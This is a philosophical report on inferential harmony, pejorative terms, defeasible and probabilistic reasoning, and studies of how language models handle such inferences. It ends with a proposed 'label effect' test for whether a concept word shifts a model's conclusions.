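Williamson (2003), in *Inference, Reference and the Semantics of Pejoratives*, rejects this diagnosis. He argues that it confuses different kinds of rules and leads to implausible claims about what pejoratives refer to and what it takes to understand them. His own account starts from reference and builds on Gottlob Frege's view that "dog" and "cur" make the same contribution to a sentence's truth but differ in what Frege called colouring. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pejorative Language* illustrates the idea with "Limey", an insult for English people. On Frege's account, "Mary is a Limey" is true if and only if Mary is English.

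Frege described colouring in terms of the images and feelings that a word evokes. *Towards a Fregean psycholinguistics* (Sander, 2023) reports that Williamson found this unhelpful and turned to Paul Grice's notion of conventional implicature, a suggestion that a word carries by convention and that does not affect whether the sentence is true. "She is poor but honest" suggests that poverty and honesty contrast, yet it is true if she is both poor and honest. Similarly, Williamson holds that "Lessing was a Boche" is true because Lessing was German, and that it conventionally implicates that Germans are cruel.

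If this is right, "Boche" has harmonious rules after all. We can infer "Boche" from "German" and "German" from "Boche", and neither step leads from a truth to a falsehood. The step from "Boche" to "cruel" can, so it is not a rule of the same kind. This also shows the difficulty about reference. If both of Boghossian's rules had to preserve truth, "Boche" would have to apply to every German and only to cruel people, which is possible only if every German is cruel.

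Williamson's objection about understanding is that non-racists reject the rules for "Boche" but know what a racist means by it, which is why it offends them. McCullagh spells out the rest of the argument. Anyone who understands the word can have thoughts that involve the concept, such as the thought that John believes Klaus is a Boche, and anyone who can have such thoughts has the concept. So having the concept does not require accepting the rules. François Recanati denies that understanding a word is enough for having the concept it expresses. McCullagh accepts the argument but points out that all its examples are reports of what someone else says or thinks. Accepting the rules could still be required for calling Klaus a Boche oneself, which Williamson agrees non-racists don't do. This seems the better reply, because it explains both why non-racists understand the word and why they won't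 use it.

Inferentialists have also tried to accommodate the point about reference. Daniel Whiting suggested in 2008 that they could say "Boche" means the same as "German". Valtonen (2022), in *Generic inferential rules for slurs and contrasting senses*, argues that a slur and its neutral counterpart apply to the same people but have contrasting senses. Mühlebach (2021), in *Neopragmatist Inferentialism and the Meaning of Derogatory Terms*, objects that accounts relying on a neutral counterpart leave out the many derogatory terms that lack one. Penco (2018), in *Refusing to Endorse*, agrees with the philosopher Eva Picardi, who criticised Williamson's reading of Dummett and thought it a mistake to separate description from expression too sharply.

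Sander adds that some words may lead hearers to a conclusion by association alone. If someone says "That bastard Conner got promoted", we can object, "Wait a minute, Conner is not a bastard." American politicians have used "welfare" as a coded reference to racist stereotypes, but if someone says that welfare spending has fallen, it would be odd to reply "Wait a minute" and deny the stereotype. Sander takes this as a sign that the word triggers the stereotype without encoding it. So a conclusion that people regularly draw from a word may not be part of its meaning.

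### Which inferences belong to the meaning?

The dispute over "Boche" is partly about whether the inference to "cruel" is part of the word's meaning. The same question arises for harmless words. People once inferred "it is a fish" from "it is a whale". When they stopped, did "whale" change its meaning, or did they learn a fact about whales? W. V. Quine argued in "Two Dogmas of Empiricism" (1951) that no principled line separates sentences that are true by meaning from those that report facts. If he is right, we could not tell which inferences are rules for the word, even with a complete record of what speakers infer.

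Jerry Fodor and Ernest Lepore used this as an objection to inferentialism in *Holism* (1992). If every inference counts towards a word's meaning, two people who disagree about anything to do with cats mean different things by "cat", and it is hard to see how they can disagree at all. If only some inferences count, inferentialists need a principle for choosing them, and Fodor and Lepore complained that inferentialists had none.

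Whether a concept is harmonious can depend on which grounds and consequences we count as part of it. According to the Topos Institute's *Taking nonlogical concepts seriously* (2024), an essay on Brandom's recent work, nobody grasps the concept of a cat without mastering the inference from "it's a cat" to "it has four legs". A biologist might call that a fact about feline anatomy instead. Suppose the ground for "cat" is "its parents were cats". If the only consequence we list is "it is an animal", the two match, because anything with cats for parents is an animal. If we add "it has four legs", they don't, because a kitten can be born with three. Anyone testing a concept for harmony therefore has to say which grounds and consequences the test covers, and the result holds only for those.

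### Inferences that extra premises defeat

The kitten also shows that many ordinary inferences are good but not certain. Mühlebach explains Brandom's distinction between two kinds. Anyone who claims that Berkeley is west of Pittsburgh is committed to the claim that Pittsburgh is east of Berkeley. By contrast, someone who is entitled to say "this is a dry, well-made match" is entitled to conclude that it will light when struck, but is not committed to it, since the match may be too cold to light. Logicians call reasoning non-monotonic if adding a premise can defeat a conclusion. (What happens to the probability of a conclusion in such cases is a question for the next section.)

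Defeat also interferes with chaining. Brandom, in *Articulating the Structure of Reasons*, uses the standard example of a bird named Tweety:

1. Tweety is a penguin. (premise)
2. Tweety is a bird. (from 1)
3. Tweety flies. (from 2)

Each step is good by itself, but the step from line 1 to line 3 is not. This is a problem for harmony because the argument looks just like the one about Lessing. We apply "bird" on the ground that Tweety is a penguin and draw the consequence that Tweety flies, which the ground does not support. If such a detour were enough to show that a concept is defective, "bird" would be as bad as "Boche". The difference is that a competent speaker who knows that Tweety is a penguin does not infer line 3 from line 2.

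The Topos Institute essay gives reasons to doubt that these inferences only look defeasible because they leave out premises. If the full argument about the cat includes "all cats have four legs", then an animal that loses a leg is no longer a cat. So we have to add "it has not lost a leg", then "it was born with four legs", then "it did not grow another after exposure to radiation", and so on. The essay argues that there is no reason to expect the list to end, and that if only the completed argument were good, hardly any of our actual inferences would be good, including those of our best science. We could instead add the single premise "nothing unusual has happened to this cat", but deciding what counts as unusual takes the same judgement that the list was supposed to replace.

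### Grounds that are not sentences

A logical detour begins with a proof, which we can write down and compare with the conclusion. But people usually apply "red" because they see something red, and what they see is not a sentence. Sellars and Brandom call this move from perception to a sentence a language entry. There are also language exits, which go from sentences to actions. In Mühlebach's example, calling someone a Boche and then hugging them warmly is as inconsistent as calling them a Boche and then saying how lovely they are.

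A sentence such as "it looks red to me" can't replace the experience as an independent ground for "red", in the way that A and B are independent grounds for "A and B". The sentence already contains "red", and Sellars argued that nobody understands "looks red" without first understanding "is red". We can still ask whether the things people call red by looking have the properties that they go on to infer, such as not being green, but as with temperature, that is a question about the world. A language model that handles only text never has the experience, so a test of its grounds for "red" can use only descriptions.

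### Starting from good and bad inferences

In *Reasons for Logic, Logic for Reasons* (2024), Ulf Hlobil and Brandom offer a formal theory that covers material inferences, including those that fail when someone adds a premise or chains them together. The theory starts with a base, which consists of a set of sentences without logical words and a list of the good implications between them. An implication may have several premises and several conclusions, and it is good if nobody can coherently accept all the premises while rejecting all the conclusions. An implication with no conclusions is good if its premises conflict.

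The only condition on the base is containment. An implication is good whenever one of its premises is also one of its conclusions, because nobody can coherently accept and reject the same sentence. The theory does not require good implications to stay good when premises are added, or to chain together.

Hlobil and Brandom then add logical words with a set of rules that Daniel Kaplan developed. Writing Γ for any premises, Δ for any conclusions and ⊢ for "implies", the rules for "not" and one of those for "if" are:

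- Γ ⊢ not A, Δ exactly if Γ, A ⊢ Δ
- Γ, not A ⊢ Δ exactly if Γ ⊢ A, Δ
- Γ ⊢ (if A, then B), Δ exactly if Γ, A ⊢ B, Δ

Each rule works in both directions and replaces an implication containing a logical word with simpler ones. If we apply the rules repeatedly, we reach implications with no logical words, which we look up in the base.

### A two-sentence base

The Topos Institute essay gives an example that we can work through by hand. The conversation is about a particular cat, so "it's a cat" is taken for granted throughout. The base contains "it has four legs" (F) and "it lost a leg" (L). There are four possible sets of premises and four possible sets of conclusions, which makes sixteen implications:

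| Premises | No conclusion | F | L | F, L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | good* | good | bad | good |
| F | bad | good* | bad | good* |
| L | bad | bad | good* | good* |
| F, L | good | good* | good* | good* |

The asterisks mark implications that do not depend on anything about cats. Seven of them are good by containment, and the one with neither premises nor conclusions is good by convention. The other eight describe how we reason about this cat. With no further premises, we can conclude that it has four legs, so ⊢ F is good. If we learn that it lost a leg, we can no longer conclude this, so L ⊢ F is bad. The bottom left entry is good because F and L conflict. The top right entry is good because we can't reject both sentences, if we ignore kittens born with three legs.

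Now we can work out some implications that contain "not" and "if":

- F ⊢ not L is good, because F and L conflict. If the cat has four legs, it has not lost one.
- L ⊢ not F is good for the same reason.
- ⊢ not L is bad, because L does not conflict with anything by itself. That it is a cat does not show that it hasn't lost a leg.
- ⊢ (if L, then F) is bad, because L ⊢ F is bad.

This small base shows why the theory has to give up chaining. We have ⊢ F and F ⊢ not L, so chaining them would give ⊢ not L. By the rule for "not", L would then be incoherent by itself, and we could never coherently say that a cat had lost a leg.

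We consulted the table in these calculations but never changed it. The logical words therefore extend the base conservatively, whatever implications it contains. Brown (2026), in *A Category-Theoretic Reconstruction of Logical Expressivism*, treats this as a condition on any new logical word.

Without chaining, however, conservative extension does not exclude tonk. Suppose we write its rules in the same two-way form, so that "A tonk B" follows from whatever A follows from and implies whatever B implies. We can no longer combine the two steps to get from A to B, so the base is unchanged. But "A tonk B" now implies itself only if B implies A, which it usually doesn't, so containment rules tonk out.

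The rules for "or" also need a change. Suppose a patient who takes one drug recovers, and so does a patient who takes another, but the two together are dangerous. Ordinary proof by cases would let us infer that anyone who took one drug or the other recovers, though they may have taken both. Kaplan's rule therefore adds a third case, in which both parts of the "or" statement hold. In a base where extra premises never defeat an implication, the third case makes no difference. If a base has no good implications except those that containment requires, the rules give exactly classical logic.

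### Grounds and consequences in the new theory

Hlobil and Brandom define the meaning of a sentence by what we could add to it to get a good implication. The cat example has sixteen possible additions, one for each implication in the table. If F is the conclusion, all but two of them give a good implication. The exceptions add L as a premise, either alone or with F repeated as a conclusion. The other fourteen give the grounds of F, the conditions under which we may conclude it. If F is the premise, twelve additions give a good implication, and these give its consequences. The meaning of F is the pair of these two sets, which Hlobil and Brandom call its conclusory and premissory roles. "Not F" has the same two sets in the opposite order. This theory is called implication-space semantics.

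This makes Dummett's pair of grounds and consequences precise, but drops his requirement that they match. We can construct a base in which "he is German" implies "he is Boche" and "he is Boche" implies "he is cruel", while "he is German" does not imply "he is cruel". This base satisfies containment, and we can add logical words to it conservatively. A base for "penguin", "bird" and "flies" has the same structure. The theory therefore allows "bird", as it should, but does not explain what is wrong with "Boche".

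### Which form of harmony survives?

Logical words can still extend a language conservatively when the inferences around them are defeasible, though this also requires containment. We can't require conservative extension or removable detours of ordinary concepts, because "temperature" and "bird" would fail.

We can still require people to be willing to stand by the inferences they make with a word when someone states those inferences without it. In Brandom's view, "if" serves this purpose by turning an inference into a claim that people can defend or deny. Someone who calls Lessing a Boche and concludes that he was cruel should be prepared to say "if someone is German, they are cruel". If they deny it, their use of the word is out of harmony with their own beliefs, and we can discover this without knowing anything about Germans. The speaker who says that Tweety is a penguin and a bird meets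 this requirement, because they never conclude that Tweety flies.

This form of harmony concerns consistency, so it can't show that a concept is good. A committed xenophobe will assert the conditional and pass the test. Mühlebach warns that spelling out the inferences behind an openly derogatory word often misses why people use it. Brandom asks the further question of whether they ought to make the inference at all, and answering it takes evidence about the people or things the word applies to.

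## What breaks when inferences hold only with high probability?

The inference from "Tweety is a bird" to "Tweety flies" is good because most birds fly, so its conclusion is only probable. An inference can also be uncertain because the reasoner makes mistakes. A student who knows the rules for "and" and "if" may still make a mistake on one line in a hundred, even though the correct conclusion follows with certainty from the premises. Language models combine both kinds of uncertainty, and a detour through a concept can fail for different reasons in each case.

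### How much certainty a detour can lose

Suppose we apply a concept C on the grounds G and then draw the consequence E. For Tweety, G is "Tweety is a penguin", C is "Tweety is a bird" and E is "Tweety flies". Write P(C | G) for the probability of C given G. This is the probability that something is so, which is different from the probability that a language model gives to a piece of text. Suppose both steps are good but not certain:

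P(C | G) ≥ 1 − a and P(E | C) ≥ 1 − b

We might expect P(E | G) to be at least 1 − a − b, but it can be far lower. What we can prove is:

P(E | G) ≥ 1 − a − b × P(C)/P(G)

The proof adds up the ways in which E can fail when G holds:

1. C may fail too. Given G, the probability of this is at most a.
2. Otherwise C holds and E fails. Overall, whether or not G holds, the probability of this is P(not E | C) × P(C), which is at most b × P(C).
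3. At worst, all the failures in line 2 occur where G holds. Given G, their probability is then at most b × P(C)/P(G).
4. So the probability that E fails, given G, is at most a + b × P(C)/P(G).

The ratio P(C)/P(G) measures how much broader the concept is than this ground. Let a and b both be 0.05. If C is twice as probable as G, then P(E | G) is at least 1 − 0.05 − 0.10 = 0.85. If C is twenty times as probable as G, the lower bound is −0.05, which guarantees nothing.

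No better bound is possible without further information. Suppose 100 things are G, 200 are C, and 95 are both, and that ten of the Cs, or 5%, lack E. If all ten are among the 95, and the five Gs that are not C also lack E, then exactly 85 of the 100 Gs have E.

If an island has 1,000 birds, of which 50 are penguins and the rest can fly, then a = 0 because every penguin is a bird, and b = 0.05 because 95% of the birds fly. There are twenty times as many birds as penguins, so the bound is 1 − 0 − 0.05 × 20 = 0. The true proportion of penguins that fly is also 0.

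The bound also distinguishes "bird" from "Boche", which looked alike when we wrote them out as detours. Speakers who use "Boche" apply it to all Germans and nobody else, so the ratio is 1 and a = 0. If most of the people they call Boche were cruel, most Germans would be cruel. Most Germans are not, so the detour fails because the step from "Boche" to "cruel" is bad by itself, whereas with "bird" both steps are good and only their combination fails.

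### When the detour is safe

Useful concepts tend to be broad. We can recognise a bird by its song, its feathers or its nest, and each of these accounts for only some of the times we call something a bird. The ratio is therefore often large, which makes the general bound too weak to explain why we trust such detours.

A better explanation is that G often tells us nothing more about E once we know C. Philosophers of science, following Hans Reichenbach, say that C screens off G from E if

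P(E | C and G) = P(E | C)

In that case the breadth of C no longer matters:

P(E | G) ≥ P(C | G) × P(E | C and G) ≥ (1 − a)(1 − b)

With a and b at 0.05, this guarantees a probability of at least 0.90 however broad the concept is. Brandom's example of temperature works this way. Once we know that water at sea level is at 100 °C, we learn nothing more about whether it is boiling from the resistance of the wire we used to measure it. The guarantee also holds if G makes E more likely among the Cs. Being a penguin, by contrast, makes a bird much less likely to fly.

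If we don't know whether C screens off G, we can keep G as a premise when we draw the consequence. The law of total probability then gives an exact answer:

P(E | G) = P(C | G) × P(E | C and G) + P(not C | G) × P(E | not C and G)

A speaker who remembers that Tweety is a penguin is in effect using P(E | C and G), the probability that a bird flies if it is a penguin.

### Adams's rule and the lottery paradox

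Logically valid arguments give a stronger guarantee. The American philosopher Ernest Adams showed in his work on conditionals that the uncertainty of a valid argument's conclusion can't exceed the sum of the uncertainties of its premises, where the uncertainty of A is 1 − P(A). If the conclusion is false, at least one premise must be false, and the probability of that can't exceed the sum of the premises' separate probabilities of being false. So if a valid argument has two premises, each with a probability of 0.95, its conclusion has a probability of at least 0.90.

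Adams's rule does not protect the argument "Tweety is a bird; if Tweety is a bird, Tweety flies; so Tweety flies" once we learn that Tweety is a penguin, even though the argument is valid. If we picked Tweety at random from the island's birds, the conditional, read as "Tweety is not a flightless bird", has a probability of 0.95. When we learn that Tweety is a penguin, that probability drops to zero, and the rule no longer guarantees anything. The term b × P(C)/P(G) in the bound is the greatest uncertainty that the conditional can have once we know G.

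Under Adams's rule, removing a detour can also raise the guaranteed minimum probability of a conclusion. Suppose A and B each have a probability of at least 0.95, and we infer "A and B" and then A again. If we track only the guaranteed minimum for each line, it is 0.90 for both "A and B" and the A we infer from it. A local reduction is still legitimate, and it removes the detour and restores the original 0.95.

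Small uncertainties add up when there are many premises. Henry Kyburg's lottery paradox, from 1961, supposes that we accept any sentence with a probability of at least 0.99:

1. A lottery has 1,000 tickets, and exactly one will win. (known)
2. Ticket 1 will lose. (accepted, since its probability is 0.999)
3. Ticket 2 will lose. (accepted for the same reason, as for every other ticket)
4. Every ticket will lose. (from all these sentences, by the introduction rule for "and")

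Line 4 contradicts line 1. Adams's rule still holds, because a thousand uncertainties of 0.001 add up to 1, which allows the conclusion to have probability 0. The contradiction arises only if we accept every sentence that is highly probable and also accept whatever follows from the sentences we accept. Kyburg restricted the rule for "and". Other philosophers deny that high probability alone justifies accepting that a ticket will lose.

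"Probably" affects the two rules for "and" differently. From "probably, A and B" we can infer "probably A" and "probably B", but from those two we can't infer "probably, A and B". So the local expansion for "and", which takes a sentence apart and rebuilds it, doesn't work inside "probably".

### Valid steps and an unreliable reasoner

Now suppose that every step ought to lead to a certain conclusion, but the reasoner gets each step right with probability only 0.99. This corresponds to Højer's condition for a model that respects a rule, with the margin δ set to 0.01. If errors are independent and uncorrected, the reasoner gets fifty steps right with probability 0.99⁵⁰, or about 0.61. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) uses the same calculation to find how many steps it takes for the chance of success to fall to s, which is about ln(s)/ln(p) if each step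 is right with probability p. The chance falls below one half after 69 steps if p is 0.99, and after 693 if p is 0.999.

For a logician, a proof and its reduced version establish the same conclusion. For an unreliable reasoner, they can differ in how often they succeed. Removing a detour through "and" saves two steps, which raises the chance of success by about 2%. A detour through "if" can have the opposite effect, because a reduction may copy the proof of A into several places. Suppose the proof of A takes ten steps, and the reasoning from A to B takes ten more and uses A five times:

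- With the detour, the proof has 22 steps, including the introduction and the elimination, and succeeds with a probability of 0.80.
- After the reduction, it has 60 steps and succeeds with a probability of 0.55.
- If the reasoner can write A down once and refer back to it, 20 steps are enough, and the probability is 0.82.

So when a model reaches a conclusion more often by one route than by another, the difference may come from the number of steps or from whether the model could write them down, rather than from the concept used along the way.

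Real models' errors are not independent. Sinha and colleagues gave models a list of words with numerical values, then showed them words one at a time and asked for a running total. All but the smallest models were almost perfect on the first step, yet even the best had less than a 50% chance of getting all of the first 15 turns right. Accuracy on individual turns also declined over the task. It declined further when the researchers planted wrong answers in the record of earlier turns, so one mistake made the next more likely. Models that reasoned in writing first did not have this weakness, and GPT-5 carried out more than 2,100 steps. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of long tasks, concludes that independent errors are a useful starting assumption but not a confirmed law. In the evidence it reviews, a long task tends either to go well or to go badly wrong, and researchers can't yet reliably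 predict which. The figure of 0.61 is therefore a baseline for comparison.

### How models handle "probably", "might" and "must"

*Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (Hasan, Greff and Grissom, 2026) tests whether models know what follows from sentences about probability. The 29 models were given 14,320 prompts covering 13 patterns of inference, ten valid and three invalid. A typical prompt states that Savir is probably going to be at the party and asks whether he might be there. Half the standard questions ask whether the conclusion follows and half ask whether it fails to follow, so the right answer for the same inference can be "yes" or "no" depending on the wording.

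The table gives accuracy over all the models and both kinds of question.

| Premises | Conclusion | Valid? | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| probably A | might A | yes | 74.3% |
| if A, then B; probably A | probably B | yes | 69.5% |
| probably, A and B | probably A | yes | 69.5% |
| B is at least as likely as A; probably A | probably B | yes | 67.4% |
| must A | probably A | yes | 63.3% |
| B is at least as likely as A; A is at least as likely as not A | B is at least as likely as not B | yes | 60.4% |
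| probably A | not probably not A | yes | 57.8% |
| probably A | probably, A or B | yes | 57.4% |
| if A, then B; probably not B | probably not A | yes | 54.7% |
| if A, then B | B is at least as likely as A | yes | 54.0% |
| probably A | certainly A | no | 68.3% |
| might A | probably A | no | 44.7% |
| probably A; probably B | probably, A and B | no | 42.8% |

The inference that models handled worst is the one behind the lottery paradox. Kyburg's name for it was "conjunctivitis".

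Many models were biased toward one answer. Qwen3 0.6B, a very small model, answered "yes" to nearly everything and still scored 55% overall. Hasan and colleagues therefore rank models by the lower of two accuracies, one for questions where "yes" is correct and one for questions where "no" is correct. Random guessing scores 0.5 on this measure, and only nine of the 29 models did better. Gemma 4 31B came first with 0.675, and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.570.

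For the strongest models, these scores mostly reflect trouble with negative questions. When asked simply whether the conclusion follows, Gemma 4 31B was right about 98% of the time for both valid and invalid inferences, and Opus 4.7 was right 89% of the time for valid inferences and 87% for invalid ones. Opus was also right 78% of the time on questions such as "Is it incorrect that…?", but only 21% of the time on "Is it not correct that…?". Hasan and colleagues acknowledge that a person may hear the latter wording as an invitation to agree. The weaker models have trouble with more than negative questions, since only ten of the 29 models beat chance even when those questions are excluded.

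One version of the conjunction items is also flawed. It says that Savir will probably attend an event and will probably give a presentation, and the model has to deny that he will probably do both. But someone who gives a presentation at an event normally attends it, so the inference is materially good even though its logical form is invalid. Claude Sonnet 4.6 rejected the inference 56% of the time in this version, compared with 96% when it concerned two people at a party. The difference may be partly because "yes" is a sensible answer about Savir.

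Hasan and colleagues scored only the first word of each answer and turned off written reasoning wherever they could. Most of the models were open and run on modest hardware. The results are therefore evidence about quick verdicts, which belong to the stated judgement sense of "infer", but they are little evidence about what the best current models conclude when they reason first.

### Do models' numerical probabilities fit together?

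Language models look better when they are asked for numerical probabilities. Imannezhad, Pothos and Wills (2026), in *Divergent patterns of probabilistic reasoning in humans and GPT-5*, reused a study in which Americans judged how likely Joe Biden and Donald Trump were to win various states in 2020. They put the same 78 questions to GPT-5 in 553 sessions, each with the age, sex, education and home state of one of the original participants. The model's probabilities for the two candidates in a state added up to 1 almost exactly, with an average error of 0.00004, compared with 0.248 for people.

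GPT-5 did less well with "and". Biden can't be more likely to win both Ohio and Missouri than to win Ohio, because winning both includes winning Ohio. People broke this rule in 58.5% of their judgements about conjunctions. GPT-5 was more coherent than people, as the paper says, but it still broke the rule in 18.8% of its judgements. It could also see its last seven questions and answers, which may have helped it stay consistent.

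This doesn't contradict the results of Hasan and colleagues, who didn't test GPT-5. GPT-5 also reasoned before giving each number. The two studies differ in the model, the reasoning and the form of the answer, so we can't tell which accounts for the better result.

*Latent Coherence* (Potash, 2026) comes closest to testing a detour. The models read, for example, several news sources' reports on a claim, together with each source's past record. In separate conversations, they estimated the probability that the claim is true, the probability that a source is careful, and the probability that the claim is true if that source is careful and if it is careless. By the law of total probability, the last three estimates determine the first. The direct estimate differed from the calculated one by an average of only 1.5 percentage points for GPT-6.1 Sol and 1.9 for Claude Opus 5.5.

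The best current models can reach nearly the same number directly and through an intermediate concept, even when they can't look back at their other answers. But Claude Haiku 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4-Pro had discrepancies that persisted when Potash reworded the questions. These were equivalent to roughly 7 to 9 points for probabilities near one half. Discrepancies were tiny when the records stated every probability and the claim did not depend on several linked parts. For some models, they were largest when the claim did depend on several linked parts and the evidence was in words. But DeepSeek's persistent discrepancies arose even when the records stated every probability. In all seven models, larger discrepancies tended to go with less accurate answers.

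### Do models infer that penguins fly?

Sentences such as "birds fly", which linguists call generics, allow exceptions without stating a probability. Kirkpatrick and Sterken (2025), in *Generics and Default Reasoning in Large Language Models*, tested 28 models, mostly from 2023 and 2024, on 20 patterns of reasoning with generics. In one pattern, a model is told that birds fly and that sparrows are birds, and it should infer that sparrows fly. In another, it is told that birds fly, that penguins are birds that don't fly, and that Tweety is a penguin, and it should infer that Tweety doesn't fly. So a model should reason from the general claim about birds by default, but follow more specific information when the two conflict.

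On the 15 least controversial patterns, which include these two, Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave the right answer about 96% of the time. Models' answers changed little when invented words such as "zarpies" replaced familiar ones, so the answers can't have depended entirely on remembered facts about birds. Good models could therefore already make defeasible inferences two generations ago.

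The models were much worse at distinguishing reasonable inferences from guaranteed ones. When asked whether we can defeasibly infer that something has a property because things of its kind generally do, they answered correctly 81% of the time on average. When asked whether the same conclusion follows deductively, they answered correctly only 25% of the time, where the correct answer was "no". Some may have read the generic "birds fly" as "all birds fly", and others may have tended to answer "yes". Written reasoning did not reliably help. Among the models that scored above 75% without it, accuracy fell by an average of 11 points when they reasoned first, sometimes because they began treating generics as universal claims or rejecting any conclusion that was not certain.

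A model that recognises a defeasible inference may still judge its strength differently from people. Kamath, Madathil and colleagues wrote 210 inferences that are likely but not certain, and found that humans and language models diverge on them (*Humans and LLMs Diverge on Probabilistic Inferences*). Such a difference would change a and b in the bound, but would not by itself make the model inconsistent.

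### Facts learned in one direction

A concept's grounds and consequences often involve the same connection in opposite directions. Feathers are a ground for calling something a bird, and we expect a bird to have feathers. A reasoner could be reliable at one of these inferences but not the other.

In 2023 this seemed to be a basic weakness of language models. *The Reversal Curse* (2023) trained GPT-3 on invented facts such as "The composer of *Abyssal Melodies* is Uriah Hawthorne". The model supplied the name from the description 97% of the time, but its accuracy was close to zero when it had to supply the description from the name. GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but could name the celebrity from the parent only 33% of the time. The problem did not arise when the fact was in the prompt, so models could reverse a sentence they were given but had trouble retrieving a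 fact from training in the reverse direction.

Later work has narrowed the problem. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. Models did worse at answering questions that reversed the order in the original text, but they were no worse at picking the right answer from a list. Written reasoning narrowed the remaining gap. In a later summary, *Empty shelves or lost keys?*, Calderon and Yona (2026) conclude that the reversal curse "is a recall problem". *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* (2026) reports a compatible result for models trained on controlled data. The failures came from word order in the training data, not from an inability to understand inverse relations, and they largely disappeared when the data included both orders.

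Changes to training also help. Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, raised a small model's success on reversed facts from almost zero to 50% with a new recipe for the training data. But success in both directions doesn't show that a model has stored them as a single fact. Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, examined models that had learned to reverse facts by filling in words hidden on either side during training. The models' internal activity for a fact was not close to the activity for its reverse, and they found no simple operation that turned one into the other, so the models seemed to have stored two separate entries. If models also store grounds and consequences separately, nothing ensures that the two match, and a researcher has to test both.

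### Is coherence the right standard instead?

Someone who thinks in terms of probability may reply that harmony is the wrong standard for inferences like these. A set of probabilities is coherent if it obeys the laws of probability, and coherence is already a standard for how G, C and E should fit together. We can coherently believe that penguins are birds, that birds usually fly and that penguins don't. If we strictly required conservative extension and removable detours, the same beliefs would count against the word "bird".

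A theorem of Bruno de Finetti's also provides a strong argument for coherence. It shows that probabilities are coherent exactly when nobody can place bets against them that are certain to make a profit. *Dutch Books for Language Models* (Andrews and Sarkar, 2026) applies this to models' forecasts of share prices. In one case, a model gave probabilities of 0.4000 and 0.3833 to two neighbouring ranges of returns, but 0.8167 to the two ranges combined. Someone who bet on each separate range and against the combined one would make money whatever happened. Across 15 models, the average guaranteed profit ranged from 0.2% to 20% of the amount staked, and irrelevant details in the prompt could increase it tenfold.

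For ordinary concepts, the reply is largely right. But coherence doesn't make beliefs accurate. Andrews and Sarkar point out that a forecaster who is certain that every share will rise by exactly 150% is coherent. The xenophobe who thinks that nearly all Germans are cruel is coherent too, and also passed the test of standing by the inferences behind "Boche".

For logical words, coherence can't replace harmony. To check whether probabilities are coherent, we must already know which sentences follow from which. If we accepted tonk's rules, every sentence would follow from every other, and coherence would require us to give them all the same probability. We need some other reason to reject tonk's rules, and harmony provides one.

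Coherence also implies a limited form of harmony for ordinary concepts. If P(C | G) is at least 1 − a, the law of total probability implies that P(E | G and C) and P(E | G) differ by at most a. So if the grounds already make the concept almost certain to apply, adding that it applies should hardly change what we expect. (The next section calls this change the label effect.) Every penguin is a bird, so a = 0 and adding the word "bird" should make no difference. If a model assigns a 1% chance to a penguin being able to fly, and 30% when we add that the penguin is a bird, its probabilities are incoherent and the word "bird" is the source of the problem.

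## How can harmony be turned into a test of a language model?

If a cake has no animal ingredients, it is vegan, and if it is vegan, it contains no butter. Some people who hear "vegan" also expect the cake to be low in calories, although a lack of animal ingredients doesn't imply that. A test of harmony should distinguish these two consequences. The basic test is to give a language model the grounds for a word, measure the probability it assigns to a conclusion, and see whether that probability changes once the word appears.

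A short search of preprints and the web found no published study that tests language models for Dummett's harmony by name, so the test described here was devised for this report. Similar work may exist under another name, since Dummett coined "harmony" for logical constants (*Logical Metainferentialism*, 2026) and a researcher studying ordinary words might never use the term.

Most of the work the search found is philosophy. In *Do Large Language Models Advocate for Inferentialism?*, Arai and Tsugawa (2024) argue that Brandom's theory suits language models better than theories based on truth conditions or on which words occur together, and they leave the experiments to others. Two speakers discussed language models at *Exploring Reasons, Rationality, and Rationalism*, a 2025 conference in Zürich. Ryan Simonelli argued that training on text alone is enough for a model to have concepts, while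 Bahareh Izadi argued that models can't take part in giving and asking for reasons. No abstract from the conference describes a test of harmony.

Two experiments come closer to such a test, though neither set out to measure what a concept word adds to its own grounds. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) set models several tasks about proofs, in which two sentences are "complementary" if either is the negation of the other. Every model sometimes got this notion wrong, often by confusing it with negation, where the order of the sentences matters. The models' judgements were also often inconsistent from task to task. Potash's *Latent Coherence*, described earlier, compared a direct estimate of a probability with one calculated through an intermediate claim.

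### Listing the grounds and consequences

We begin by listing the grounds and consequences of a concept, using a source other than the model under test, such as a dictionary, a legal standard or a panel of speakers. According to Arai and Tsugawa's account of training, a model learns "all bachelors are unmarried" and "brown cows are dangerous" from text in the same way, and nothing marks the first as a matter of meaning and the second as a claim about the world. If we asked a model for the consequences of "vegan" and it included "low in calories", our standard would contain the fault we are testing for.

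In our example, the ground G is "the cake has no animal ingredients" and the concept C is "vegan". The list of consequences includes "the cake contains no butter". We also test "the cake is low in calories", which is not on the list, because writers often associate it with the word "vegan". If we tested only the listed consequences, we could not detect conclusions that the model draws from the word but that the ground does not support.

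Next, we check that the model draws the concept from the ground. We supply G and ask it to complete "so the cake is" with either "vegan" or "not vegan". *From Drift to Coherence* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) shows how to measure this exactly for models whose probabilities are available, by fixing a small set of answers and reading off the probability of each. If "vegan" gets p and "not vegan" gets q, the probability of "vegan" given these two options is p/(p + q). Suppose it is 0.97 (all figures in this example are invented).

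If the probability were only 0.5, the test could not use this ground, because the word would carry a good deal of information that G lacks. Other probabilities could then reasonably change after the word.

### The label effect

We now ask about each conclusion twice, once after G alone and once after G followed by "so the cake is vegan". The label effect is the difference:

label effect = P(E | G, C) − P(E | G)

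Here E is the conclusion, and the probabilities are those the model gives to its answers. The ground stays in the prompt both times because removing it could discard information that affects the conclusion, such as the fact that Tweety is a penguin when the conclusion is that Tweety can fly.

| Text before the question | Contains no butter | Low in calories |
|---|---|---|
| the ground alone | 0.96 | 0.15 |
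| the ground, then "so the cake is vegan" | 0.97 | 0.35 |
| label effect | +0.01 | +0.20 |

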